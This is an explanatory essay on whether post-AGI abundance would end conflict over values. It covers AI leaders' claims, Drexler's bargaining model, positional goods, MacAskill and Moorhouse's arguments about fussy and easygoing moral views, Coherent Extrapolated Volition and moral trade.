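# Will post-AGI abundance let nearly everyone get most of what they value?

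## What is the claim that abundance ends conflict over values, and who makes it?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Several companies are trying to build it, and their leaders often describe the result as abundance, in which AI and robots make goods and services so cheap that material need disappears. This prediction often comes with a further hope that nearly everyone could then have most of what they value. The reasoning is that people fight largely because there is not enough to go round, so once there is enough, people with different values will have little left to fight over. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse examined this hope in *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, and accepted part of it but rejected the rest.

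How far the hope holds depends on how much extra resources add to a given value. Most things people buy have diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit adds less value than the one before. A second winter coat matters less than the first. Some values also have a ceiling. Someone who wants to reach a healthy old age near her friends has a bounded value, and because the ceiling is low, limited resources nearly satisfy it. Other values are linear, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good. A person who thinks the best use of matter is to support as many happy lives as possible will care about the second galaxy exactly as much as the first.

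The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach, which Forethought puts at about 20 billion galaxies. If everyone now alive took an equal share, each would have two or three galaxies, which seems enough to meet any private want. But for the person with the linear value, half the endowment is only half as good as the whole.

### Three meanings of "most of what they value"

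Suppose a woman wants a warm house, good health and time with her grandchildren. She also believes that other planets should stay untouched and uninhabited. Her neighbour wants much the same house and health, but he believes that happy people should live on every planet that can support them.

One can ask whether the two of them get what they want for themselves. Abundance plainly helps here, and both can have the house. One can also ask whether the world as a whole goes the way each of them thinks it should, and there plenty may make matters worse. While neither could reach another planet, they had no quarrel worth the name. Cheap spaceflight gives them one. Finally, one can ask whether the future is in fact any good, which is a different question again, because both of them may be wrong about planets. (Some philosophers doubt that there is a fact to be wrong about. One can still put the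 question from within any particular moral view.)

MacAskill and Moorhouse largely accept the hope that abundance will give people what they want for themselves. They deny that this would make the future mostly great, meaning more than half as valuable as the best feasible future, the one we would get if things went exceptionally well. Part of their reason is that, by some values, more is always better. Much of their disagreement with the optimists comes from confusing the question of what people want for themselves with the other two questions.

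### What the heads of the AI companies say

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, comes nearest to the full claim. He explained what he calls "radical abundance" to the journalist Billy Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. In his account, if AI helps to develop fusion, better batteries and superconductors, energy will cost next to nothing. We could then desalinate enough seawater to end water shortages, and split seawater to make rocket fuel, which over some decades would open the asteroids to mining. After that, Hassabis said, we no longer live in a "zero-sum resource-constrained world", where one party's gain is another's loss. A profile in TIME reports that he expects global conflicts over scarce resources to dissipate.

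Perrigo objected that people would still amass wealth by mining the asteroids, and that land is finite. Hassabis conceded that people will probably still want power, which he said "has to be addressed politically". He sees scarcity as a major source of conflict and inequality, but not the only one. So even the most hopeful of the lab leaders is talking about conflict over resources. The fusion and asteroid mining in his story would not stop two people from disagreeing about how a third should live.

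He has become more openly unsure about how the wealth will be shared. In 2022 he told Perrigo that radical abundance should leave less room for inequality. At Davos in January 2026, he said he did not know "if we have the right institutions" to distribute the new wealth fairly, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. When he spoke to Fortune the following month, he still predicted radical abundance and a "new renaissance" within 10 to 15 years (Lichtenberg 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). His July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, is more guarded. He writes that we "could" reach a point where resources no longer limit progress, and his list of unsolved questions includes which economic models would let everyone thrive in a "post-scarcity world".

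Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that AI would create enough wealth to meet everybody's needs, provided that society managed it responsibly. He proposed taxing companies and land to spread the wealth, and warned that without a change of policy most people would end up worse off than they were then. *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) reduces the condition of responsible management to a parenthesis, saying that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" we could in theory have anything else.

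In 2026 the claim became still more conditional. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, describes widespread flourishing but says it is "not guaranteed". He fears a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence, as quoted in Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026). That same month OpenAI published a policy paper with ideas ranging from public wealth funds to shorter workweeks, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026). OpenAI's June policy agenda (2026) defines "universal prosperity" as a future where everyone can have an excellent life. Days later Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that such a future will not come automatically and that everyone should have the chance of a meaningful share. Altman's latest statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the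 future* (30 November 2026), written with Greg Brockman, is mainly about control. It argues that AI should empower people and that there should be limits on how far it outstrips them.

The promise of an excellent life for everyone is very large, but it covers only personal wants. A person could have an excellent life while the world went in a direction she found appalling.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic talks more about cures and discoveries than about abundance. In the Davos conversation with Hassabis, he listed curing cancer, eradicating tropical diseases and understanding the universe, alongside "immense and grave risks". He also stood by his forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published the same month, he argued for progressive taxation as an answer to concentrated wealth. Landymore (2026)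 reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei's most recent essay, of 30 November 2026, calls for a "speed limit" on AI development, chiefly because AI may soon be able to build its own successors.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, makes the strongest claim about wants themselves. At Davos in January 2026 he predicted that robots would outnumber people and, if things went well, would fully meet human needs. He has also predicted a "universal high income" rather than a basic one.

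*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, places most company leaders in a "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus that does not address the hard questions. That seems a little harsh on Hassabis and Altman, who do ask who gets the wealth. But the survey is right about values, because none of the four has argued that rich people with incompatible ideas of a good world will stop trying to impose them.

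### The accelerationists and their critics

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that growth is the source of nearly everything good, and that intelligence and energy, each feeding the other, can make whatever we want and need abundant. He claims that abundance ends want, not that it ends conflict, though readers often take the manifesto for the purest statement of the view that plenty brings harmony. He qualifies even the claim about want, since he thinks human wants and needs are infinite and therefore expects there always to be jobs. He thinks material abundance opens up space for religion, politics and choices about how to live, which people have always argued about even when they had enough to eat. He also wants America and its allies to stay militarily strong, which suggests he doesn't expect abundance to remove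 every reason to fight.

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to start in 2022, is even further from promising peace. Its adherents want civilisation to grow and use ever more energy, first a planet's worth, then a star's, then a galaxy's. Someone who valued that growth for its own sake would have a nearly linear value, so no amount of abundance would be enough for them.

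The best-known attack on these ideas is a 2024 paper in *First Monday* on "the TESCREAL bundle", by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. The acronym covers transhumanism (the use of technology to surpass human limits), extropianism (an early and very optimistic branch of it), singularitarianism (the expectation of runaway machine intelligence), cosmism (a programme of spreading into space), rationalism (here, an online community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism (the attempt to do the most good with given resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight). Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They charge that the promise of a utopia through AGI, together with talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity, lets companies escape responsibility for systems that harm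 marginalised people now and concentrate power in a few hands. MacAskill helped to found effective altruism and is a leading longtermist, so the charge applies to critics of easy abundance like him as well as to its proponents.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already replied to an earlier version of the thesis in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They argued that the acronym groups together movements with different histories and opposed politics, and that it leaves out a long left-wing tradition of hoping that technology will free people. The grouping is a real weakness, because Andreessen's manifesto names "existential risk" among the ideas he is fighting, while effective altruists have spent years and a great deal of money on reducing that risk. But the reply does not answer the point about incentives. A promise of plenty for all, some years from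 now, is useful to a company whatever its intellectual origins, which is a reason to look for an argument that does not depend on trusting the people who make the promise.

### Drexler's argument

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes such an argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The name comes from the economic term "Pareto-preferred", which describes a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A Paretotopian outcome is a reachable future in which almost everyone is better off than today, and which a wide range of people would therefore strongly prefer to the present. Drexler doesn't assume that people become generous. He assumes they compete for shares of a total, so that one party's gain is another's loss, and asks how much the competition is worth to them.

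Two parties start with 0.5 each of a total of 1. If the total cannot grow, their interests are directly opposed. If it grows by half, both can gain, but each still has a strong reason to grab a larger share. If it grows a thousandfold, an equal share is 500 and a 90% share is 900. Drexler compares these two shares and says that the difference looks small from where the parties now stand. He argues this with diagrams, and the amounts here are added for illustration.

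He assumes logarithmic utility, a common way to model diminishing returns, in which each doubling of a person's resources adds the same amount of value. An equal share of 1,000 is 500, a thousand times the starting 0.5, so the gain is ln 1000 = 6.91. A 90% share is 900, which is 1,800 times the start, so the gain is ln 1800 = 7.50. Raising the share from 50% to 90% therefore adds 0.59 to the gain.

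Suppose a party can accept the equal share or fight for the 90%, and that losing the fight means missing the expansion and staying at 0.5, a gain of zero. If value is logarithmic, the equal share is a gain of 6.91 and the 90% share is a gain of 7.50. Fighting is then the better choice only if the chance of winning is above about 92%, which is true of few wars. If value is linear, the gains are 499.5 and 899.5, and a chance of about 56% is enough.

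| Growth in the total | Gain from an equal share (log) | Gain from a 90% share (log) | Chance of winning needed (log) | Chance of winning needed (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41% | 29% |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | 80% | 53% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 times | 13.82 | 14.40 | 96% | 56% |

Abundance gives the party with logarithmic utility a reason to settle, and more abundance gives it a stronger one. For the party with linear value, further abundance stops helping at around a tenfold expansion. Drexler adds that a conflict might destroy a great deal, perhaps the world, which gives most people another reason to settle. This barely affects the linear party. Risking its original 0.5 as well changes the chance of winning it needs before it prefers to fight by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because everything anyone owns today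 is tiny compared with a share of the expanded resources.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists other conditions that must also hold: power must stay spread out enough that nobody can impose an outcome, defence must take fewer resources than attack, and people must believe in the coming expansion strongly enough to act on it now. The survey also raises the question of what would prevent a "last scramble" for position just before the abundance arrives. Drexler allows that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". He also asserts that stable defence is possible between unequal parties, but leaves the argument for this to further work.

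Drexler gives the most important qualification to his argument in a footnote. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between a 50% and a 90% share is ln 1.8, or 0.59, whatever the total. It looks small only beside the 6.91 that both parties gain when the total grows a thousandfold. His example is a person with $100,000 a year who might move up to $200,000, or might instead receive either $100 million or $200 million. The logarithm treats the two doublings as equal, but most people would care far more about the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which one judges it, and that his argument requires the parties to face what is in effect a single decision, made from today's position, about the whole expansion.

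The argument depends on when the parties decide whether to fight. Suppose the expansion has already happened and each party holds 500. One of them considers a fight that would leave it with 900 if it wins and 100 if it loses. With logarithmic utility, it should fight if its chance of winning is above about 73%. The thousandfold increase in wealth doesn't change this threshold, which is the same for a fight today over the original total of 1, with 0.9 for the winner and 0.1 for the loser. In Drexler's model, the parties keep the peace because a fight could make them lose the expansion. Once they have it, that reason is gone, so they have to make any bargain beforehand, and it has to remain binding afterward.

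His windfall example could have another explanation, though. Perhaps people care little about the second hundred million because the first would nearly satisfy their wants, and they would care just as little once they were rich. Their value would then be bounded, or close to it, and the gap in value between the shares would close as the total grew. (If utility is minus one divided by what one holds, for instance, a thousandfold expansion makes the gap a thousand times smaller.) Such people would have as little to fight about after the expansion as before it. But if their indifference depends only on their current wealth, they will get used to their 500 and begin to care about the other 400.

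## Which wants can plenty satisfy, and which can it not?

People may want something simply because a neighbour has it. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch distinguished the material economy, whose output can keep growing, from an economy of positional goods, whose worth depends on having more or better than others. His examples included scenic land, uncrowded suburbs, senior jobs and the degrees that lead to them. Growth can double the number of cars on the road, but it can't double the share of people in the top tenth. Hirsch argued that as incomes rise, people bid more for the same few positional goods, and many end up no closer to having them.

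Land in a desirable location is the clearest example of something plenty cannot give to everyone who wants it. Robots could build fine houses on cheap sites, and fast transport could bring more sites within reach of a city. Virtual reality might even give everyone a convincing view of Central Park, but none of these would add apartments overlooking the real park.

Economists who model the world after AGI also find that some things stay scarce. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that computing power can do all valuable work. The supply of computing power then drives growth, and a person's wage tends towards the cost of the computing power that could replace them. People can make more computing power, but unimproved land and radio spectrum are in fixed supply however capable machines become, so their owners can charge for that scarcity.

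In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health about how much they cared about having more than others. One question offered a choice between earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the smaller income, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others. Respondents cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least in holidays. The choices were hypothetical, and one school of public health is an unusual sample. But if AGI multiplied every income by a thousand, the people who chose to be ahead would still earn the same relative to everyone else.

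One person's wish to be the richest alive is fully satisfied once she has more than everyone else. But Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that when many people have that wish, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. It helps a little that people care about different contests. A chess player and a gardener can each come first among the people whose opinion matters to them, and more free time might lead to more contests.

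The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that plenty may not give people purpose either. If machines do everything better than we can, perhaps even raising children, nobody needs our effort. He thinks games and goals we set ourselves could provide some purpose.

### Why a wonderful future might fall far short

Most of us would still be delighted with a world where everyone is healthy and free, even if a few people envied their neighbours' view. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe such a world, which they call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. But they argue that this world may not even be mostly great.

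MacAskill and Moorhouse value a future by comparing it with a gamble between extinction, which counts as 0, and the best feasible future, which counts as 1. They place the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the two. Anyone who calls common-sense utopia mostly great is therefore saying that it is worth more than 0.5, so getting it for certain would be better than taking the coin toss. Most people would readily say so, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their own view is not the intuitive one.

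They argue first that a contented society can easily get something badly wrong. For most of the time since farming began, people have lived with slavery or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. The citizens of common-sense utopia might own digital minds as we own software. If those minds have experiences, most of the beings in existence could be property. Giving digital minds the vote might be no safer, because they could multiply until they outvoted everyone else, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks human values matter especially.

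People might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Today, health and money improve a life according to nearly any theory of well-being, so the theories seldom conflict in practice. A civilisation that can design minds will have to choose between these theories. A galaxy of machines in constant bliss is close to the best possible outcome if only experience matters, but nearly worthless if friendship and achievement matter too. People might never notice that they had chosen wrongly, because the mistake need not make anyone unhappy.

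How much one error matters depends on whether success elsewhere can make up for it. In a toy model from MacAskill and Moorhouse, it can't. The model defines the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034. MacAskill and Moorhouse place the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, which scores 0.64. A mostly-great future needs at least half that score, which only about six draws in a thousand reach.

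This result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. But a society wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably also better than average at deciding who gets the stars. If a single draw fixed all five factors, about 13% of futures would be mostly great.

The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because it multiplies positive numbers and so never gives a negative value. Yet a civilisation could spread suffering to a great many stars. When a reader raised this omission in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left negative futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they did not consider them very unlikely. Including them would make the average future worse, so the omission does not favour the pessimistic conclusion. It does affect what we should do, because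 giving humanity more power is a good idea only if the future is likely to be better than extinction. Moorhouse also warned that a low score does not imply misery. A world with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value could still contain real joy and be far better than ours.

### Does a ceiling on value help?

MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask which moral views would count a wide range of futures as mostly great. They call these views easygoing and the rest fussy.

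On a linear view, a future must be vast to come close to the best feasible one. A perfect society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Settling every galaxy would not be enough either, because each parcel of matter adds its own value to the total, and the best feasible future puts nearly every parcel to its best use. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that use to be far better than almost any other. They point out that wealth, city sizes and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes all have a few extreme cases far above the rest, and they cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. That is thin evidence about minds nobody has yet built. Their better argument is that someone unsure how much better the best use is should give weight to the chance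 that it is enormously better, and that chance dominates the average.

Linear views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this off-putting. A ceiling on value would avoid it, and if common-sense utopia came close to that ceiling, the easygoing view would be right.

Suppose the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is vast, perhaps infinite, and probably holds many other civilisations, so everything humanity could ever do would change its total value very little. A short enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight, so in practice this view is close to linear despite its ceiling. If value follows the curve 1 − e<sup>−x</sup>, for instance, and using the entire cosmic endowment raises x by 0.01, then using half of the endowment achieves 50.1% of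 the possible gain. If there are no other civilisations, however, the ceiling could make a difference.

A view can instead put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes. This is awkward too, because the view can then prefer one option even when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value for the universe. The view also still needs a way to combine good and bad.

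A view that puts a ceiling on value could score goods and bads separately, on mirror-image curves, and add the two scores. Suppose a common-sense utopia, which takes up one star system, scores 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. Suppose also that civilisation fills all 10<sup>22</sup> stars in reach with flourishing, except for one part in 10<sup>22</sup> that goes to something bad. The goods score almost 1, but the bads fill one star system, so they score −0.5. The total is just under 0.5, so the future is not mostly great. The same fraction of the world's $400 trillion of wealth would be a few millionths of a cent. A higher ceiling would make the view more tolerant of bads, but also more nearly linear.

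Or one could subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the curve to what remains. This view is easygoing, because one bad star system in 10<sup>22</sup> hardly changes the balance. But it has a problem when the balance is close to zero. If just enough galaxies of happiness cancelled out a million galaxies of misery, the whole would count as no better than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it count as mostly great. Forethought notes that if the view also puts no limit on how bad things can get, it may even favour extinction, since a small chance of a terrible future would outweigh a large chance of a good one.

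MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong. It is strange that one happy star system could redeem a million galaxies of misery and the good that offsets it, but some readers will find it even harder to believe that one bad star system could halve the value of a flourishing universe. Those readers have a reason to keep an easygoing view.

Someone unsure how to value the future might split her confidence equally among three views: a linear view that gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001, and two bounded views that each give it 0.8. The plain average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. But that average assumes the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. The gap matters more on the linear view under the methods of comparison that MacAskill and Moorhouse find most plausible.

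### What would very rich people want?

The argument so far concerns which moral views are plausible. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) says that people who doubt there are moral facts can replace "the correct view" with whatever they would prefer after ideal reflection. The number of people who will hold linear values matters to these doubters, and to anyone asking whether people will get what they value. Few people hold such values today, but wealth could make them common.

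A simplified version of a model in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) shows how a person who gets richer can end up spending almost everything on one want. She gets √x units of value from spending x dollars on basic goods, and 0.025y from spending y dollars on something she values linearly, such as simulated copies of herself. An extra dollar on basics adds 1/(2√x) units, which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400, so she spends her first $400 on basics and the rest on copies. With $10,000 she spends 96% of her money on copies, and with $1 million she spends 99.96%, even though her taste for them hasn't changed.

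This gives some people hope for altruism, because they expect private comforts to lose their appeal long before the wish to do good does. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that wants that diminish slowly will come to dominate spending, but they see no guarantee that those wants will be altruistic. A selfish person can also have linear values, and value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000. Someone else might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized art than a rival has, which would be Hirsch's problem on a larger scale. Others may follow an ideology and build shrines without end. Patient people will also save more and so come to own more, but they too can be selfish or mistaken. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear values as among people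 in general. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, then about one in a hundred people with linear values would be.

Today's billionaires are the closest we have to a test. MacAskill and Moorhouse put their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. Fortune (2025) reports that American billionaires gave or pledged $185 billion over a decade, equal to 3.25% of their wealth. It also reports that only nine of the 256 signatories of the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half one's fortune, have followed through, although the pledge lets them wait until they die.

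Billionaires leave much of the other 94% invested rather than consuming it, perhaps because they plan to give later, like running the company, or want to stay richer than the next person on the list. They are also far poorer than someone who owned a galaxy would be. So the figures are only weak evidence against the hope for altruism, as MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say.

People may instead divide their money into fixed shares. Forethought observes that when people learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others, they very rarely shift spending from themselves to good causes. They act as if their budget for doing good were fixed. People would behave this way if the value they got from each kind of spending were logarithmic, as Drexler assumed in his model. Someone who gives away 6% as a millionaire would then also give away 6% as the owner of a galaxy, and no single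 want would ever dominate their spending.

Forethought still considers linear values reasonably likely among the very rich, because even a weak linear want will guide further spending once other wants are nearly satisfied. The disagreement is about whether most people have such a want. Current spending can't settle this, because nobody has yet been rich enough for a weak linear want to affect what they buy.

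### The Saturation View

Linear views also imply that if one kind of life yields the most happiness per unit of resources, the best feasible future is that life copied across every galaxy in reach. MacAskill finds this hard to accept. He thinks a world with the same number of excellent but very different lives would be better, even if most of them were slightly less happy. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, he proposes a theory on which each additional near-copy of a life adds less value.

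The theory arranges all possible kinds of experience in a space, with similar ones close together. MacAskill compares it to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lights. Each good experience sends current to the light above it and to the lights nearby, and a better experience sends more. As the current grows, brightness rises ever more slowly and never passes a maximum. The value of the world is the total brightness, minus a similar total for suffering. In a toy version with nine cells, where a current of x gives a brightness of x/(x + 1), endless copies of one life can light at most six cells and so always score below 6, while a varied population can approach 9. But a second copy of a life still adds almost as much as the original, and the loss becomes serious only when near-copies are extremely numerous, so the view is roughly linear at familiar scales.

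MacAskill, replying to comments on *The Saturation View*, concludes that this view is hard to satisfy even though it puts a ceiling on total value. A future full of joyful and varied human lives could still leave out most possible kinds of experience if it contained no alien or artificial ones. Covering the full range might take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, far more than the hundred billion happy people of common-sense utopia would provide.

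Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from the variety. If everyone in a world is identical and has the best possible life, giving most of them different and slightly worse lives harms some people and benefits nobody. Yet on the Saturation View, the change can be an improvement. A later post, *The Reified Referent*, goes further and argues that a pattern that perhaps nobody ever experiences cannot be valuable in itself, and that treating it as valuable means imagining a spectator who doesn't exist.

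MacAskill answers that most of us would choose a long life of varied, wonderful experiences over our single best moment repeated forever, and that the same preference for variety should hold across lives. The comparison is imperfect, because one person enjoys the whole of a varied life but nobody lives all the lives in a varied universe. His other answer, which is more convincing, is that if a change must benefit someone to be an improvement, then nature, art and knowledge are valuable only for what they do for someone. The woman who wants distant planets left untouched, though no one will ever visit them, would then have to give up her view too.

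## Could people with rival values share the future by agreement?

Someone who wants distant planets left untouched and someone who wants people living on them might come to agree if they thought about it for longer. One of them may have a fact wrong, or may not have heard an argument that would change their mind. If most moral disagreements are like this, people with better information and more time would come to agree, and would not need to divide the future between them.

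### Would reflection bring agreement?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a superintelligent AI that relies partly on this hope. The AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured together. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky treats moral mistakes similarly. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wants to become someone who doesn't hate, the AI should not count the murder among the things Fred really wants.

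The AI acts only where these improved wishes agree, and otherwise leaves options open and waits for people to decide. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people can outweigh a vague preference held by 60%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than making something specific happen. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point that humanity could replace, and by the final draft he was no longer sure that the rules about disagreement belonged in it.

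Leaving options open can favour one side. If an AI waits for the two neighbours to agree about the planets, the planets will stay empty, which is what the woman wants.

Yudkowsky also accepted that a selfish majority might win. If 80% of people turned out to care nothing for others, they might let anyone with a computer create sentient beings and torture them, or take away the other 20%'s say. He refused to rule this out with a list of rights, because he expected to get at least three in ten of them wrong. As a safeguard, he considered letting a single person look at the predicted outcome and switch the machine off. In a later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he and his co-editors reserve the proposal for people who are extremely confident that they can give an advanced AI complicated goals.

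How much this procedure could settle depends on how closely people would agree after reflection. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that they would agree closely enough. People agree about health and money today because these help with almost any aim, and they often agree about other things because dissenting would bring them trouble. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon Church, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation that ended plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

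Past moral progress is not much more reassuring. We judge it by modern values, so history naturally seems to have been heading towards them. Much of it also happened because the people being wronged protested. Chickens can't do that, and digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude wouldn't do it either.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. They think humanity has walked about ten metres. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place, which someone who expects agreement would deny.

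They doubt that people would agree, whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, reflection may lead people to the same beliefs, but the truth could seem so alien that few would act on it. Some would avoid learning it, perhaps by choosing AI advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers. If there are no moral facts, it is hard to see why people's values would converge. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on which experiences are best, and on which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. A surprising number of readers of early drafts were more hopeful, and thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of finding the right values and acting on them.

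### Trading without agreeing

People can often make a deal without settling who is right. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that he will give up meat and she will give 1% of her income to the poor. Each considers the result well worth their own small sacrifice.

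Moral trade can work even between opponents. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights campaign, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which they both support. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each would see the two political donations as equivalent to a single $500 donation to their own side. Each would still prefer the Oxfam deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

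Ord noted that such trade is strikingly rare. Forethought expects advanced AI to remove some of the obstacles, since AI negotiators could search for deals with little effort and draw up contracts that nobody could break, whereas Victoria and Paul had to trust each other. There would also be more to trade. An impatient group could take resources that are available soon and leave later ones to a patient group. A group that doesn't mind risk could accept a galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

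Agreement is easiest when two groups care about different places. Suppose one group values all the resources near Earth at 100 points and all the distant ones at 1, and the other group does the reverse. If each gets half of the near resources and half of the distant ones, each has 50.5 points out of a possible 101. If the first group instead takes everything near and the second takes everything distant, each has 100. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar bargain, in which most people turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and a small group of utilitarians fills every other galaxy with as much well-being as it can.

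This kind of bargain would not satisfy the woman who cares about distant planets, because sending her neighbour far away would put him where she doesn't want him. Two religions that want to build on the same hilltop have the same problem, however many other hills there are.

### When everyone wants the same galaxies

Suppose several groups have linear values, and each wants all the matter within reach for a purpose the others consider worthless. A group with a third of the resources gets a third of the possible value by its own standard. The shares add up to one, so at most one group can get more than half, and if none does, the future isn't mostly great by any group's standard. Trade doesn't help, because whatever one group gains another loses.

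Drawing lots for the whole endowment wouldn't help on average either, since if value is linear in resources, a one-in-three chance of everything is worth the same as a guaranteed third. The future would be mostly great for the winner, but the losers would get nothing.

If only about 1% of people with linear values are altruists, and everyone has equal wealth, the altruists would start with about 1% of the resources that people with linear values are competing for. They might also disagree among themselves.

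The exception is a hybrid good, a single use of resources that serves two values at once. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could fill the galaxies with beings who are both blissful and wise. If such beings were 80% as good as each side's own ideal, both sides would get 80% of what they want instead of the 50% they would get from an even split. But even a perfect hybrid only doubles what two equal groups get. Forethought points out that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal according to a hundred different values, which probably doesn't exist in most cases.

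Even two values, such as bliss and wisdom, may be hard to combine, because the most efficient way to produce each is probably very specific. Similar values are not always easier to combine. Two people who both want the universe to worship a god, but disagree about which god, may gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with an environmentalist.

Values that need few resources are much easier to accommodate. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that a very rich world should satisfy them, an aim they call "epsilon-magnanimity" after the mathematician's symbol for a tiny quantity. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of it could give everyone alive $40,000 a year along with excellent healthcare. World output would have to reach 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. In a world that rich, they think whether the powerful are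 generous at all matters more than how generous they are. For example, a planner who cares only slightly about animals might permit factory farming while other ways of producing meat are expensive, but would ban it once the cost of a ban became trivial.

Such generosity would take almost nothing from the linear groups, and it would protect everyone in case one of the neglected values was right. But Bostrom and colleagues limit the proposal to values that have some support, face no direct opposition, and lose out only because resources are scarce. The proposal covers the woman's warm house, but not her wish to keep every distant planet empty. It also doesn't settle who gets the remaining resources.

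### Paying for what everyone wants a little

Groups with rival linear values may still share a weaker value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* is about this possibility. A moral public good, such as poverty relief in distant countries, is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, though each would rather others paid for it.

The paper's full model adds a shared good, such as new civilisations of flourishing people, to the choice between basic goods and copies of oneself. Ten billion people each have $10,000, for a total of $100 trillion. A person still gets √x units of value from spending x dollars on basics and 0.025y from spending y dollars on copies. She also gets (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)g from the g dollars that everyone spends in total on the shared good.

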